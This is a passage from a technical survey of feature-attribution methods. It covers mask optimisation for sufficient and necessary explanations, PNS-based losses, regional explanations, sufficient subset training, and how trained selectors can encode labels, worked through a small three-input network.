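Proving that a set is sufficient can take minutes or hours per image, even on small networks. Other methods search for the set without a proof, using gradient descent, which is also used to train networks. Each step only requires running the network and computing how its output responds to small changes in the input, so these methods can be used on much larger networks.

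Gradient descent can't search for the smallest sufficient set directly. A feature is either in the set or out of it, and the set is either sufficient or not, so there is no slope to follow. Two changes create one. The set becomes a *mask* with a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1 for each feature, and the requirements become penalties in a loss function. The mask blends each actual value $v_i$ with a value $b_i$ from the replacement rule:

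$$x_i(m) = m_i v_i + (1 - m_i)\, b_i$$

At $m_i = 1$ the feature keeps its value, and at $m_i = 0$ the replacement takes over. A typical loss has up to four terms:

$$L(m) = L_{\text{suf}}(m) + L_{\text{nec}}(m) + \lambda \sum_i m_i + \mu \, \text{TV}(m)$$

The sufficiency term is small when the output on the masked input stays close to the original output. The necessity term uses the reversed mask, $1 - m$, to replace the features the mask keeps, and is small when little of the prediction remains. The third term adds λ for each feature kept. Without it, a mask of all ones would be the best solution, because keeping everything preserves the prediction and replacing everything removes it. The last term, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values, so it favours connected regions over scattered pixels. It is needed only for images, time series and similar data,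 since the columns of a table have no natural neighbours.

*NeuroMask* (Alzantot, Widdicombe and colleagues, 2019) uses a simple loss without a necessity term. The method starts with random weights $W$, turns each into a mask value with a sigmoid function, multiplies the image by the mask and runs the network on the result. The loss combines the cross-entropy between the original class and the new output with a size term and a smoothness term. Gradient descent adjusts $W$ and leaves the network unchanged. The size term pulls every weight towards −20, where the mask value is about 0.000000002, so a pixel stays visible only if the cross-entropy term outweighs that pull. Alzantot and colleagues judged the masks by eye, which can show whether they look sensible but not whether the visible pixels are sufficient.

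### What the relaxation gives up

A low loss does not prove that the set is sufficient for every completion or that every feature in it is needed. The sufficiency term is computed only on the replacements that the method tried, and gradient descent may settle on a mask far from the best one.

The three-input network shows both problems. With a baseline of zeros and the actual input (1,1,1), the masked input is the mask itself, so the score is $\max(0, m_1 + m_2 - 1) + m_3 - 0.5$. The loss is the size penalty minus this score, with λ = 0.2. If all three mask values start at 0.4, the ReLU is off and small changes to $m_1$ or $m_2$ don't affect the score, so the penalty pushes both to 0 while $m_3$ rises to 1. The result is {3}, with a loss of −0.3. If the values start at 0.6, the ReLU is on and all three rise to 1, with a loss of −0.9. The two searches differ only in their starting values,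 yet the one that starts at 0.4 stops at an explanation with a higher loss.

Turning the mask back into a set of features can also change the prediction. The usual method keeps every feature whose mask value exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. The mask (1, 0.45, 0.45) gives a score of 0.4, so the prediction is still positive. Cutting the mask at 0.5 leaves only feature 1, and the input (1, 0, 0) scores −0.5, which makes the prediction negative. The loss was computed with the fractional mask values, so one has to test the final set separately, at least with the same replacement rule.

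### Preservation and deletion

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, set out two objectives for images that many later methods build on. In the "preservation game", the mask keeps as little of the image as possible while the score of the class stays high. In the "deletion game", it removes as little as possible while the score collapses. With $f_c$ for the score of class $c$, the two losses are

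$$\lambda \sum_i m_i - f_c(x(m)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda \sum_i (1 - m_i) + f_c(x(m))$$

In both losses, $m_i = 1$ means that pixel $i$ stays. The first is a sufficiency loss, and the second is a necessity loss for the removed pixels. Fong and Vedaldi tried three replacements for these pixels: a constant colour, random noise and a strong blur.

Fong and Vedaldi found that minimizing the deletion loss often produced masks that lowered the network's score without removing the object. One mask added fine swirls along the rim of a cup. Another created sharp artefacts in the sky but left the pole it was supposed to delete. A mask with a free value for every pixel can introduce a new pattern that lowers the score, much as an adversarial attack does, and the loss decreases however the score is lowered. This is the main reason for the smoothness term. They also learned the mask at a low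 resolution (28 by 28 for one network), enlarged it, and shifted it by a few pixels at random during the search, so that its effect could not depend on exact positions.

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, combined the two objectives. They call the solutions to the separate problems the smallest sufficient region and the smallest destroying region, and they look for one mask $M$ that does well as both. Their loss is

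$$\lambda_1 \text{TV}(M) + \lambda_2 \text{AV}(M) - \log f_c(x(M)) + \lambda_3 f_c(x(1 - M))^{\lambda_4}$$

where AV is the average mask value and $f_c$ is the probability of the class. The logarithm makes it very costly for the kept region to lose the class. The exponent $\lambda_4$, which they set to 0.3 for ImageNet, keeps up the pressure on the removal term when the probability is already low. A remaining probability of 0.01 would add only 0.05 to the loss without the exponent, given their $\lambda_3$ of 5, but it adds about 1.26 with it.

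Dabkowski and Gal also warn that every replacement introduces new evidence. A green patch, for example, may suggest grass and therefore animals such as giraffes. They therefore chose the replacement at random during the search, using a blurred copy of the image half the time and a random colour with noise otherwise. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) instead samples the missing region from a generative model that takes the rest of the image into account.

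In a picture of several seals, part of one seal's face was enough for over 90% confidence, while the smallest destroying region was much larger. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports the opposite pattern, in which deletion generally needs fewer pixels than preservation. The two findings are compatible. If any one of several parts is enough for a class, as with the seals, keeping one part preserves the class, but removing the class requires deleting them all. If the network needs several parts together, deleting one removes the class, but preserving it requires keeping them all. Which region is smaller depends on the network, the image, and how well the replacement removes evidence.

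### Passing gradients through a yes-or-no choice

Treating $m_i$ as a probability avoids blended features. At each step, the method draws a binary mask that keeps feature $i$ with probability $m_i$, and the loss is the average over such draws. The mask (1, 0.45, 0.45) no longer appears to preserve the prediction, because with a baseline of zeros, features 2 and 3 both disappear in 0.55² ≈ 30% of the draws, which changes the prediction.

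The difficulty is that a drawn 0 or 1 doesn't move when its probability changes slightly, so the gradient through the draw is zero almost everywhere. There are two common ways around this. The *Gumbel-Softmax* method replaces the binary draw with a smooth approximation. For a yes-or-no choice, it draws $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

$$z_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\left[\log\frac{m_i}{1 - m_i} + \log\frac{u}{1 - u}\right]\right)$$

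where σ is the sigmoid function. The value exceeds 0.5 with probability exactly $m_i$, and a low temperature $T$ pushes it close to 0 or 1. The randomness comes only from $u$, so the gradient with respect to $m_i$ exists. But a low temperature also makes the gradient vary greatly from one draw to the next.

The *straight-through estimator* runs the network on a binary mask, then computes the gradient as if the mask equaled its probabilities. This is convenient but biased. For example, if the loss were $z^2$, its average over binary draws would be $m$, so the correct gradient is 1. The straight-through gradient is $2z$, which averages $2m$, so at $m = 0.1$ the average update is a fifth of the correct size.

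The predicted class causes the same problem as the binary mask because it stays constant until it suddenly changes. Most losses therefore use the class probability or the score before the final layer. A method can then reduce its loss by raising the network's confidence, even if the predicted class was never at risk of changing.

### One objective for both gaps

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, by Bharti and colleagues, writes the trade-off between sufficiency and necessity as a single number. It combines the two distances from the earlier definitions of ε-sufficiency and ε-necessity. The sufficiency gap runs from $f_S(v)$, the average output with $S$ kept, to the original output $f(v)$. The necessity gap runs from $f_{\bar S}(v)$, the average with $S$ replaced, to the overall average $f_\emptyset(v)$. With a weight α between 0 and 1, the combined gap is

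$$\Delta(S) = \alpha \, \Delta_{\text{suf}}(S) + (1 - \alpha)\, \Delta_{\text{nec}}(S)$$

Bharti and colleagues minimise this subject to a limit on the number of features. They prove that if $\Delta(S) = \varepsilon$ and α is strictly between 0 and 1, then

$$\Delta_{\text{suf}}(S) \leq \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta_{\text{nec}}(S) \leq \frac{\varepsilon}{1 - \alpha}$$

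Both gaps are distances, so neither is negative, and dropping the necessity term from the sum cannot increase it. This gives $\alpha \Delta_{\text{suf}}(S) \leq \varepsilon$, and dividing by α gives the first bound. Dropping the sufficiency term instead gives the second. The proof works for any set, including one returned when gradient descent stopped too early. At α = 0.9, a combined gap of 0.01 limits the sufficiency gap to about 0.011 but the necessity gap only to 0.1.

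The bound applies to the network's average output, so it can hold even when some completions change the prediction. Suppose a network outputs 0.6 on the original input, 0.2 on half the completions and 1.0 on the other half. The average over completions is still 0.6, so the sufficiency gap is zero, even though half the completions fall below a decision threshold of 0.5.

The case α = 0.5 also has a game-theoretic interpretation. If $S$ and the remaining features are the two players in a game, $S$ as a whole has a Shapley value. Bharti and colleagues prove that this value is at least the distance from $f(v)$ to $f_\emptyset(v)$ minus the combined gap. When the combined gap is small, the Shapley value therefore attributes most of the output's deviation from its average to $S$.

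For larger inputs, Bharti and colleagues relax the set to a mask and add size and smoothness penalties. They learned a separate mask for each brain scan in 1,000 steps, using Gumbel-Softmax, and filled the removed pixels with values from the average training image.

### How the size penalty chooses the explanation

The three-input network is small enough to solve exactly. Let the output be 1 for a positive prediction and 0 for a negative one, and let the free features take random binary values. The original output is 1, and the overall average output is 0.625. With α = 0.5, the gaps are as follows.

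| Set | Sufficiency gap | Necessity gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| {1} or {2} | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |
| {3} | 0 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |
| {1,2} | 0 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |
| {1,3} or {2,3} | 0 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| {1,2,3} | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding a penalty of λ per feature makes the total loss 3λ for all three features, 0.0625 + 2λ for a pair containing feature 3, 0.1875 + λ for feature 3 alone, and 0.375 for the empty set. The best set for each λ is the one with the lowest total. With α = 1, the loss doesn't measure necessity, so the total for {3} is only λ.

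| Penalty λ | Best set, α = 0.5 | Best set, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| between 0 and 0.0625 | {1,2,3} | {3} |
| 0.0625 to 0.125 | {1,3} or {2,3} | {3} |
| 0.125 to 0.1875 | {3} | {3} |
| 0.1875 to 0.375 | empty | {3} |
| above 0.375 | empty | empty |

At a boundary, the sets on either side have equal loss. With α = 0.5, raising λ from 0.05 to 0.2 changes the explanation from the whole input to the empty set, although the network, the input and the replacement rule stay the same. The set {1,2} is an abductive explanation, but it never has the lowest loss in either column because {3} has the same gaps and fewer features.

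The thresholds also depend on the scale of the output. If the output is the raw score instead of the class, all three features are best for λ below 0.375, {3} is best between 0.375 and 0.5, and no pair is ever the single best choice. A penalty of 0.1 therefore selects a pair when the output is the class, but all three features when it is the score.

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, criticise the earlier objectives because the network's response, the mask's area and its smoothness are "not commensurate", so different weights give different masks with no clear way to compare them. They instead fix the area $a$ in advance and find the mask of that area with the highest score. To enforce the area, they sort the mask values and penalise their distance from a list with the right number of zeros followed by the right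 number of ones. The penalty also has a weight, but they make this weight as large as the computation allows, so its exact value hardly matters. They control smoothness by searching only among masks that are smooth by construction.

In the three-input network, fixing the number of features removes the dependence on the output's scale. With α = 0.5, the best single feature is {3} and the best pairs are {1,3} and {2,3}, whether the output is the class or the score. The user still has to choose that number, but "the best two features" is easier to understand than "the best set at λ = 0.1".

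Fong and colleagues then repeat the search for several areas and report the smallest one whose mask reaches a chosen score. For a picture of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher score than the whole image. They state that no smaller mask could reach the chosen score, which would be a kind of minimality. But this claim depends on gradient descent finding the best mask for each area. They also tried only six areas, from 5% to 80%, so when they report 20%, a mask covering 12% might also have been enough.

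The weight α must be chosen as carefully as the size limit, and its effect cannot be judged from one limit alone. Bharti and colleagues tested it on a table of simulated data and a table of Californian incomes, each with ten features. For 100 cases per table, they found the best sets of up to 3, 6 or 9 features and compared them with the sets chosen for necessity alone. With a limit of three features, the sets changed steadily as α rose. With six, even a little weight on sufficiency changed them considerably. With nine on the simulated data, they stayed mostly the same until α passed 0.8 and then changed sharply.

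Penalty settings can also affect comparisons between sufficient and necessary sets. When Bharti and colleagues trained networks to explain a smile classifier, they used size penalties of 1 for sufficiency and 0.1 for necessity, and smoothness penalties of 10 and 100, respectively. The necessary sets were larger. The definitions could explain this, but a size penalty ten times lower would also tend to produce larger sets. On the brain scans, they used the same penalties for both, which makes the sizes easier to compare.

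Weights are also hard to carry over from one paper to another. Dabkowski and Gal report a size weight of 0.001 for ImageNet, and their size term is an average between 0 and 1. If the formula is implemented as written, the size term adds at most 0.001 to the loss, which would barely penalize keeping the whole image. Either the small masks they show result from other parts of the training procedure, or their code scales the terms differently from the formula.

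### Losses based on the probability of necessity and sufficiency

A weighted sum allows good sufficiency to compensate for poor necessity, whereas PNS requires the sufficiency and necessity tests to both succeed in the same draw. In the three-input network, {3} has a PNS of 0 but is the best set under the combined loss for some values of λ. A set with a PNS of 0 is also a poor starting point for gradient descent, since small changes to the set may leave its PNS at 0. Most methods therefore optimise separate or smoothed versions of the two tests.

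Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, write sufficiency and necessity into a loss function for networks that classify graphs or their nodes. Their method, CF², combines a factual term for sufficiency (whether the selected part of the graph preserves the prediction) with a counterfactual term for necessity (whether removing that part changes it). They tested it on graphs where a known pattern determines the label. CF² had the best accuracy and F1 scores overall, except that one competitor was 0.62% more accurate on one dataset. Tan and colleagues argue that CF² does well because the factual term helps the explanation cover more of the true pattern, while the counterfactual term keeps out parts that don't belong to it. Among the competing methods, those built on factual reasoning scored better on sufficiency and those built on counterfactual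 reasoning scored better on necessity, which fits this account.

*Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) stays closer to Pearl's probability of necessity, which is conditional on both the cause and the outcome having occurred. Its method, FANS, therefore perturbs inputs in two stages. In the factual stage, it selects samples that match this condition. In the interventional stage, it changes the features in those samples and measures the output. FANS estimates sufficiency with a second two-stage test, then combines the two estimates into a probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS).

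The distribution of samples that match a condition can be complicated. FANS approximates it by drawing repeatedly from observed samples, giving more weight to those that fit the condition better. It then uses gradients to search for the subset with the highest PNS. The events in the PNS also depend on a boundary and a threshold, which FANS chooses to make the PNS as high as possible. A high PNS therefore partly reflects the choice of favourable events, and the scores of two subsets may refer to slightly different events.

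### TimePNS

In July 2026, Ma and colleagues presented TimePNS, which explains classifiers of time series such as heart recordings. They consider it too expensive to optimise PNS directly, so they train in two stages. The first stage learns a sufficient mask $M$ over time steps and signals, with the loss

$$L_{\text{suff}} = \lambda_{\text{js}} L_{\text{js}} + \lambda_{\text{mask}} L_{\text{mask}} + \lambda_{\text{con}} L_{\text{con}}$$

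$L_{\text{js}}$ measures how far the classifier's output probabilities move when random values replace everything outside the mask. These values come from a normal distribution with the training data's mean and variance at each time step. $L_{\text{con}}$ penalises abrupt changes in the mask over time. $L_{\text{mask}}$ compares each entry's probability of staying, $\pi$, with a target rate $r$:

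$$\pi \log\frac{\pi}{r} + (1 - \pi)\log\frac{1 - \pi}{1 - r}$$

With a target of 0.1, for example, the penalty is 2.3 for a mask entry that is always kept and about 0.1 for one that is never kept. The term therefore keeps the mask sparse without forcing every entry towards zero. The straight-through estimator passes gradients through the binary masks.

The first stage also trains a model of the hidden factors assumed to generate the series. The model includes how each factor influences the others, both at the same time and later. Ma and colleagues use it because overwriting part of a recording can break its dependence on the rest and produce a series that could not occur. In the second stage, they set one hidden factor at one point in time to a reference value, compute the effects on the other factors, and turn the result back into a series. The factor's necessity score is the fall in the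 classifier's confidence on this series.

These scores supervise a *gate*, which decides how much of each hidden factor to preserve, through the loss

$$L_{\text{necessity}} = L_{\text{clf}} + \lambda_{\cos} L_{\text{align}}$$

The first term penalizes gated factors that fail to preserve the original prediction. The second penalizes differences between how each factor's gate values and its necessity scores rise and fall over time. The gated factors then feed into the network that produces the final mask. None of these losses measures whether the prediction changes when the selected part of the series is removed, so necessity influences the mask only indirectly.

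The alignment term also compares only the shape of the two patterns, so necessity scores that rise from 0.01 to 0.02 give the gate the same target shape as scores that rise from 0.4 to 0.8. Changing one factor at a time misses the effects of changing several together. In the three-input network, setting any single feature to 0 lowers the score from 1.5 to 0.5, so all three features look equally necessary. But setting features 1 and 3 to 0 together changes the prediction, while setting features 1 and 2 to 0 together does not.

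Ma and colleagues first tested TimePNS on three synthetic datasets where the positions that determine the label are known. They used a transformer as the classifier and compared TimePNS with six other methods. The table reports the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which measures how well a method ranks the true positions above the others, and the area under the recall curve (AUR), which measures how many of the true positions it finds across thresholds.

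| Dataset | AUPRC, best competitor | AUPRC, TimePNS | AUR, best competitor | AUR, TimePNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqComb-MV | 0.688 | 0.746 | 0.429 | 0.316 |
| LowVAR | 0.896 | 0.919 | 0.900 | 0.803 |
| FreqShapes | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.643 | 0.640 |

TimePNS ranks the positions best on all three datasets but never has the highest recall. On SeqComb-MV and LowVAR, it misses clearly more of the true positions than the best competitor. One might expect lower recall from a filter that removes doubtful positions, but Ma and colleagues treat the true positions as both sufficient and necessary, so a method designed to find necessary positions should ideally find them all.

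For real recordings, where the true positions are unknown, they kept or removed the top-ranked positions and measured the effect on the predictions. TimePNS did best on both tests for all three datasets, and the second training stage improved both results. They also compared TimePNS with TimeX and TimeX++, two methods aimed mainly at sufficiency, by replacing positions that only one of the two methods being compared had selected. Among the confident cases, replacing the positions selected only by TimePNS had the larger effect more often in five of six comparisons.

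For one epilepsy recording, three explanations were all sufficient but differed greatly in how necessary they were. TimeX, TimeX++ and TimePNS each selected half of the recording, and each half preserved the prediction well. Removing TimeX's half lowered the confidence by only 0.001, compared with 0.514 for TimeX++ and 0.740 for TimePNS. The half that TimeX left out must therefore have been almost enough by itself. This is a single example, and half a recording is a large explanation, but the two halves are related in the same way as {3} and {1,2} in the three-input network.

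### Explaining a whole region

The methods so far explain a single prediction. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, published by Chen, Liang and colleagues in September 2026, instead looks for a region $A$ of inputs and a region $B$ of outputs such that the output falls in $B$ when, and only when, the input lies in $A$. Their method, SNRE, draws one input from inside $A$ and another from outside it, independently of each other. The regional PNS is therefore a product:

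$$\text{PNS}(A, B) = P(f(x) \in B \mid x \in A) \cdot P(f(x) \notin B \mid x \notin A)$$

Suppose that the eight binary inputs to the three-input network are equally likely and $B$ is a positive prediction. For the region $x_3 = 1$, the first factor is 1 and the second is 0.75, since three of the four inputs with $x_3 = 0$ are negative, all except (1,1,0). The regional PNS is therefore 0.75, although {3} has a PNS of 0 as an explanation of the prediction at (1,1,1). The local PNS is 0 because features 1 and 2 keep that prediction positive when feature 3 is replaced. The regional PNS is higher because it covers all inputs, and in most of them features 1 and 2 are not both 1.

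SNRE describes $A$ with a quadratic formula, as the set of inputs where

$$g(x) = x^\top W x + w^\top x + c \leq 0$$

This lets pairs of features interact. For the three-input network, $g(x) = 0.5 - x_3 - x_1 x_2$ is at most 0 exactly when $x_3 = 1$ or $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. The region therefore contains all five positive binary inputs and no others, so its PNS is 1.

To learn the region by gradient descent, SNRE replaces hard membership with a number between 0 and 1. Write $a_j$ for the degree to which training input $x_j$ lies inside $A$, scaled so that these degrees add up to 1, and $\bar a_j$ for the same quantity outside $A$. Let $s_B$ be the degree to which an output lies in $B$. SNRE maximises

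$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \Big[\sum_{j} a_j \, s_B(f(x_{jk}))\Big]\Big[\sum_{j} \bar a_j \,\big(1 - s_B(f(x_{jk}))\big)\Big]$$

so the loss is the negative of this quantity. Here $x_{jk}$ is a mixture that takes the features favoured by a learned mask from input $x_j$ and the others from input $x_k$. The first bracket is high when inputs inside $A$ give outputs in $B$, and the second is high when inputs outside $A$ don't. After training, SNRE keeps the features whose mask values exceed 0.5. The objective has no size term, so nothing in it directly rewards a smaller number of features.

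Chen, Liang and colleagues tested SNRE on four tables: edible and poisonous mushrooms, late loan payments, phishing websites and German credit risk. $B$ was an output of at least 0.5 for the loan payments and at least 0.8 for the other three. They compared SNRE with 11 methods that learn rules and 6 that use necessity and sufficiency, including FANS, CF² and LENS (from Watson and colleagues).

| Dataset | SNRE | Best rule method | Best other necessity-and-sufficiency method |
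|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 0.988 | 0.966 | 0.836 |
| Late loan payments | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.538 |
| Phishing websites | 0.950 | 0.893 | 0.730 |
| German credit | 0.750 | 0.720 | 0.546 |

These are PNS values on unseen data, averaged over five runs. The last column is a weak measure of the quality of those methods. Most of them return features or scores, so Chen, Liang and colleagues converted their results into boxes around the average values of inputs with outputs in $B$. Such a box may be a poor region even if the features are well chosen. The comparison with the rule methods is fairer, and SNRE's lead over them is sometimes small. On German credit, SNRE scored 0.750 with a standard deviation of 0.020, and the runner-up scored 0.720 with a standard deviation of 0.034.

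A region $A$ with a high PNS works as a simpler classifier that imitates the network. The first factor of the PNS is the region's precision, the share of inputs in $A$ that the network places in $B$, and the second is the share of inputs outside $A$ that the network places outside $B$. How much simpler the region is depends on the number of features. On the phishing data, SNRE took about 12 minutes to train and had 9,452 trainable parameters, far fewer than the 87,509 of the best rule method but still too many for a person to read. A region can imitate the network well on typical data without showing which features support a particular prediction, so it is better suited to describing the classifier as a whole than to explaining one loan decision.

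## Training a network to select the features, and how the selection can give away the answer

The searches in the previous section start over for every input. A *selector* is a network trained on many inputs to output a mask, so it can explain a new input in a single run. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) calls such methods amortised, because the computation spent on one training run is spread over all later explanations.

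Two early examples, L2X and INVASE, train a selector together with a second network, the predictor. The selector reads the whole input $x$ and draws a set $S$ of features to keep. The predictor receives the positions and values of those features and has to output the label $y$. Together they maximise the average of

$$\log p(y \mid S, x_S) - \lambda |S|$$

where $|S|$ is the number of features kept. INVASE uses this penalty, while L2X fixes the number in advance. To explain an existing network, one trains the pair on that network's outputs instead of the true labels. The explanation is still post-hoc, although it is the new predictor that tests the selected features.

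A network can also learn to select features for its own predictions. This approach is not post-hoc, since the training changes the weights. The explanations apply to the new network, so they don't help a user who wants to understand one already in use.

### Sufficient subset training

Bassan and colleagues train networks of this second kind with a method they call *sufficient subset training*. Each training step runs the network twice:

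1. The network reads the input and produces two outputs from the same hidden layers: the usual class scores, and a number between 0 and 1 for each feature.
2. The features whose numbers reach a threshold of 0.5 form the set $S$.
3. The features in $S$ keep their values, a replacement rule fills in the rest, and the same network classifies the result.

The loss has three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}}$$

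The prediction loss compares the first classification with the true label. The faithfulness loss compares the second classification with the first, so the selected features should preserve even a wrong prediction. The size loss adds up the numbers from the explanation output. Bassan and colleagues set λ to 1 and tuned ξ for each dataset.

The replacement rule in step 3 can be a fixed baseline, random draws or an attack, depending on which of the three kinds of sufficiency the network should learn. The attack (robust masking) changes only the features outside $S$, by up to 0.12 for images.

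The threshold in step 2 has no slope, which causes the problem from the previous section. Unless the code adds something like the straight-through estimator, the faithfulness loss gives the explanation output no direct signal about which features to keep. The loss can still adapt the rest of the network to whatever features are in the set. In one MNIST result that fits this reading, the sets stayed at about half of the pixels when ξ was close to 0. Bassan and colleagues think that the explanation output's weights hardly changed from their random starting values, and that an arbitrary half of the image was probably sufficient anyway.

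### Small sets, fast answers and a different network

The table gives the main results. The pass rate is the share of test inputs on which the set preserved the prediction, judged by the same rule as in training. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

| Dataset | Masking | Features kept | Pass rate | Change in accuracy |
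|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | robust | 1.42% | 99.28% | +0.15% |
| MNIST | random draws | 0.65% | 99.11% | +0.36% |
| MNIST | black | 23.69% | 96.52% | −1.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | robust | 12.99% | 90.43% | −1.96% |
| ImageNet | robust | 0.46% | 80.88% | −4.7% |
| IMDB | placeholder | 28.96% | 98.05% | −0.89% |
| IMDB | random words | 49.7% | 95.67% | −0.87% |
| SNLI | placeholder | 39% | 95.88% | −0.32% |
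| SNLI | random words | 53.69% | 95.35% | −0.61% |

Each explanation took about a thousandth of a second for text and less for images. On ImageNet, Anchors took about two minutes per image and SIS took more than four. Training on ImageNet took about 80 hours, compared with 21 for an ordinary network. Anchors could explain about 1,800 images in the extra 59 hours, so the method saves time only for users who need many explanations.

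The sets selected by the trained network are not always better than those of the post-hoc methods. On ImageNet, SIS kept fewer pixels (0.15%) and had a pass rate of 77.32%, while Anchors kept 20.29% and had a pass rate of 88.94%. The trained network's clearest advantage is on SNLI, where SIS passed the placeholder test on only 49.29% of inputs, though SIS also kept only a third as many words.

In these comparisons, Anchors, SIS and gradient search explained normally trained networks, while sufficient subset training explained networks trained on masked inputs. The results therefore don't show that sufficient subset training finds better sets for any given network. Robust masking also resembles adversarial training, which makes predictions harder to change, so even an empty set might pass. On ImageNet, replacing the attack with random draws from the same range reduced the sets to 0.07% of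 the image, and 80.05% of them still passed the corresponding test. The few remaining pixels may therefore contribute little to the pass rate.

The MNIST sets from robust training support this suspicion. When the pixels outside each set were replaced with black, the network kept its prediction on only 11.82% of images, about as often as it would with an empty set. Set size also depends on details of training. On CIFAR-10, changing only the attack's step size varied the average set size from 7.2% to 19.7%, while the pass rate stayed close to 90%.

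### How a selection can act as a code

A more serious failure is *encoding*, in which a trained selector passes a sufficiency test by signalling the answer through its choice of features. For example, a selector might classify a whole photograph and then show only one background pixel, at the bottom left for "cat" and at the bottom right for "dog". A predictor trained alongside it can learn to output "cat" whenever the bottom-left pixel is visible, whatever its colour. The pixel then preserves the prediction every time, though it contains no information about cats.

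L2X did something very similar on MNIST. When Jethani and colleagues limited it to one pixel per image, its predictor still recognised 96.0% of the digits. The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the class in the position of the pixel.

The training objective rewards selections that give away the answer. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution keeps at most one feature per input. MNIST easily meets the second condition, with 784 pixels per image and ten classes. Selections of more than one feature can also encode how confident the prediction should be, since $n$ features allow $2^n$ different selections.

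In a subtler version of this problem, the selector leaves out features that determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. Troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, indicates whether to look at a heart scan or a chest X-ray. A selector can read the troponin value and show the predictor only the relevant image. The predictor can infer from the choice of image whether troponin was abnormal, but the user never learns that troponin played a part.

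Sufficient subset training has the same weakness in principle, because the network that selects the features also makes the second prediction. Its pass rates can't rule out that the selection encodes the answer. A code based on position is easiest to read when placeholders surround the kept words, and much harder when random words do. On SNLI, the sets selected by a network trained with placeholders passed the placeholder test 95.88% of the time but the random-word test only 44.81%. On IMDB, the rate fell from 98.05% to 75.7%. Either a positional code or a lack of training on random words would cause such a drop.

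### Defining encoding and leakage

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn the intuition into a definition. Let $X$ be a random input, $Y$ its label and $e(X)$ the set that the selector chooses. The selector encodes if, for some share of inputs above zero,

$$P(Y \mid X_S = v_S,\; e(X) = S) \;\neq\; P(Y \mid X_S = v_S)$$

The right side uses only the values shown, while the left side also uses the fact that the selector chose to show them. $Y$ can be the true label or, to explain a model, the model's output.

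Suppose the three-input network's eight binary inputs are equally likely, and a selector shows feature 1 when the prediction is positive and feature 2 when it is negative. Three of the four inputs with $x_1 = 1$ are positive, so that value alone implies a 75% chance of a positive prediction. But the selector shows feature 1 only when the prediction is positive, so anyone who knows this rule can be certain. Averaged over the eight inputs, the shown values alone give the correct class a probability of 0.56, compared with 0.53 from knowing only how common each class is.

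Puli and colleagues prove that encoding requires two conditions. First, the values of the features shown must not determine whether the selector chose those features. Second, given those values, the label's probabilities must depend on whether the selector chose those features. A selector that always shows the same features fails the first condition, so it can't encode, even if the features are useless.

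Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning*, use the same inequality to define *label leakage* and add *feature leakage*, in which the selection reveals the values of hidden features. In their example, the label is the sum of two independent binary features:

| Input | What the selector shows | Label |
|---|---|---|
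| (1,1) | first feature is 1 | 2 |
| (0,1) | second feature is 1 | 1 |
| (1,0) | second feature is 0 | 1 |
| (0,0) | nothing | 0 |

The selector hides five of the eight values, yet the whole input can always be worked out from what it shows. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector avoids both kinds of leakage if and only if the probability of choosing a set depends only on the values in that set, not on the label or the hidden features.

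Nearly every method in the earlier sections violates this condition, because it uses the whole input to choose features. But a selector that returns only abductive explanations still never leaks the prediction. Each such explanation is sufficient over the whole domain, so its values already determine the network's prediction, and knowing that the selector chose it adds no information about that prediction.

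A selector that shows sufficient features can still leak the values of the features it hides. Suppose it shows {3} whenever $x_3 = 1$, and {1,2} at the input (1,1,0). Seeing {1,2} then reveals that $x_3$ is 0. Oosterhuis and colleagues argue that feature leakage implies label leakage when features and labels are correlated, but this case is an exception, since $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ already guarantees a positive prediction. Sufficiency within a small ball doesn't prevent label leakage, because an input outside the ball can have the same values on the kept features and a different label.

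### Judging the selection with a separately trained network

If the predictor has learned a code, the selection can be tested with a different network. This network should not be trained on the selector's masked inputs, because it can learn the same code. Jethani and colleagues therefore train their test network, EVAL-X, on inputs with random masks that keep each feature with probability 0.5. The positions of the visible features then carry no information about the label, so EVAL-X has to rely on their values.

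They also built a selector, REAL-X, that learns against a predictor trained in this way. The table compares accuracy on MNIST.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing. On chest X-rays that either showed an enlarged heart or were normal, it fell from 75.0% to 54.0%. Two radiologists ranked four methods on 50 of these X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, compared with 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X.

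Random masks prevent the network from learning a code, but they don't always expose a selector that encodes. Puli and colleagues show this with three random bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The label equals $a$ with probability 0.9 if $c = 1$, and equals $b$ with probability 0.9 if $c = 0$. A selector that may show only one bit shows $a$ when $c = 1$ and $b$ when $c = 0$. As in the troponin case, the selector's choice depends on a feature it doesn't show, which here is $c$.

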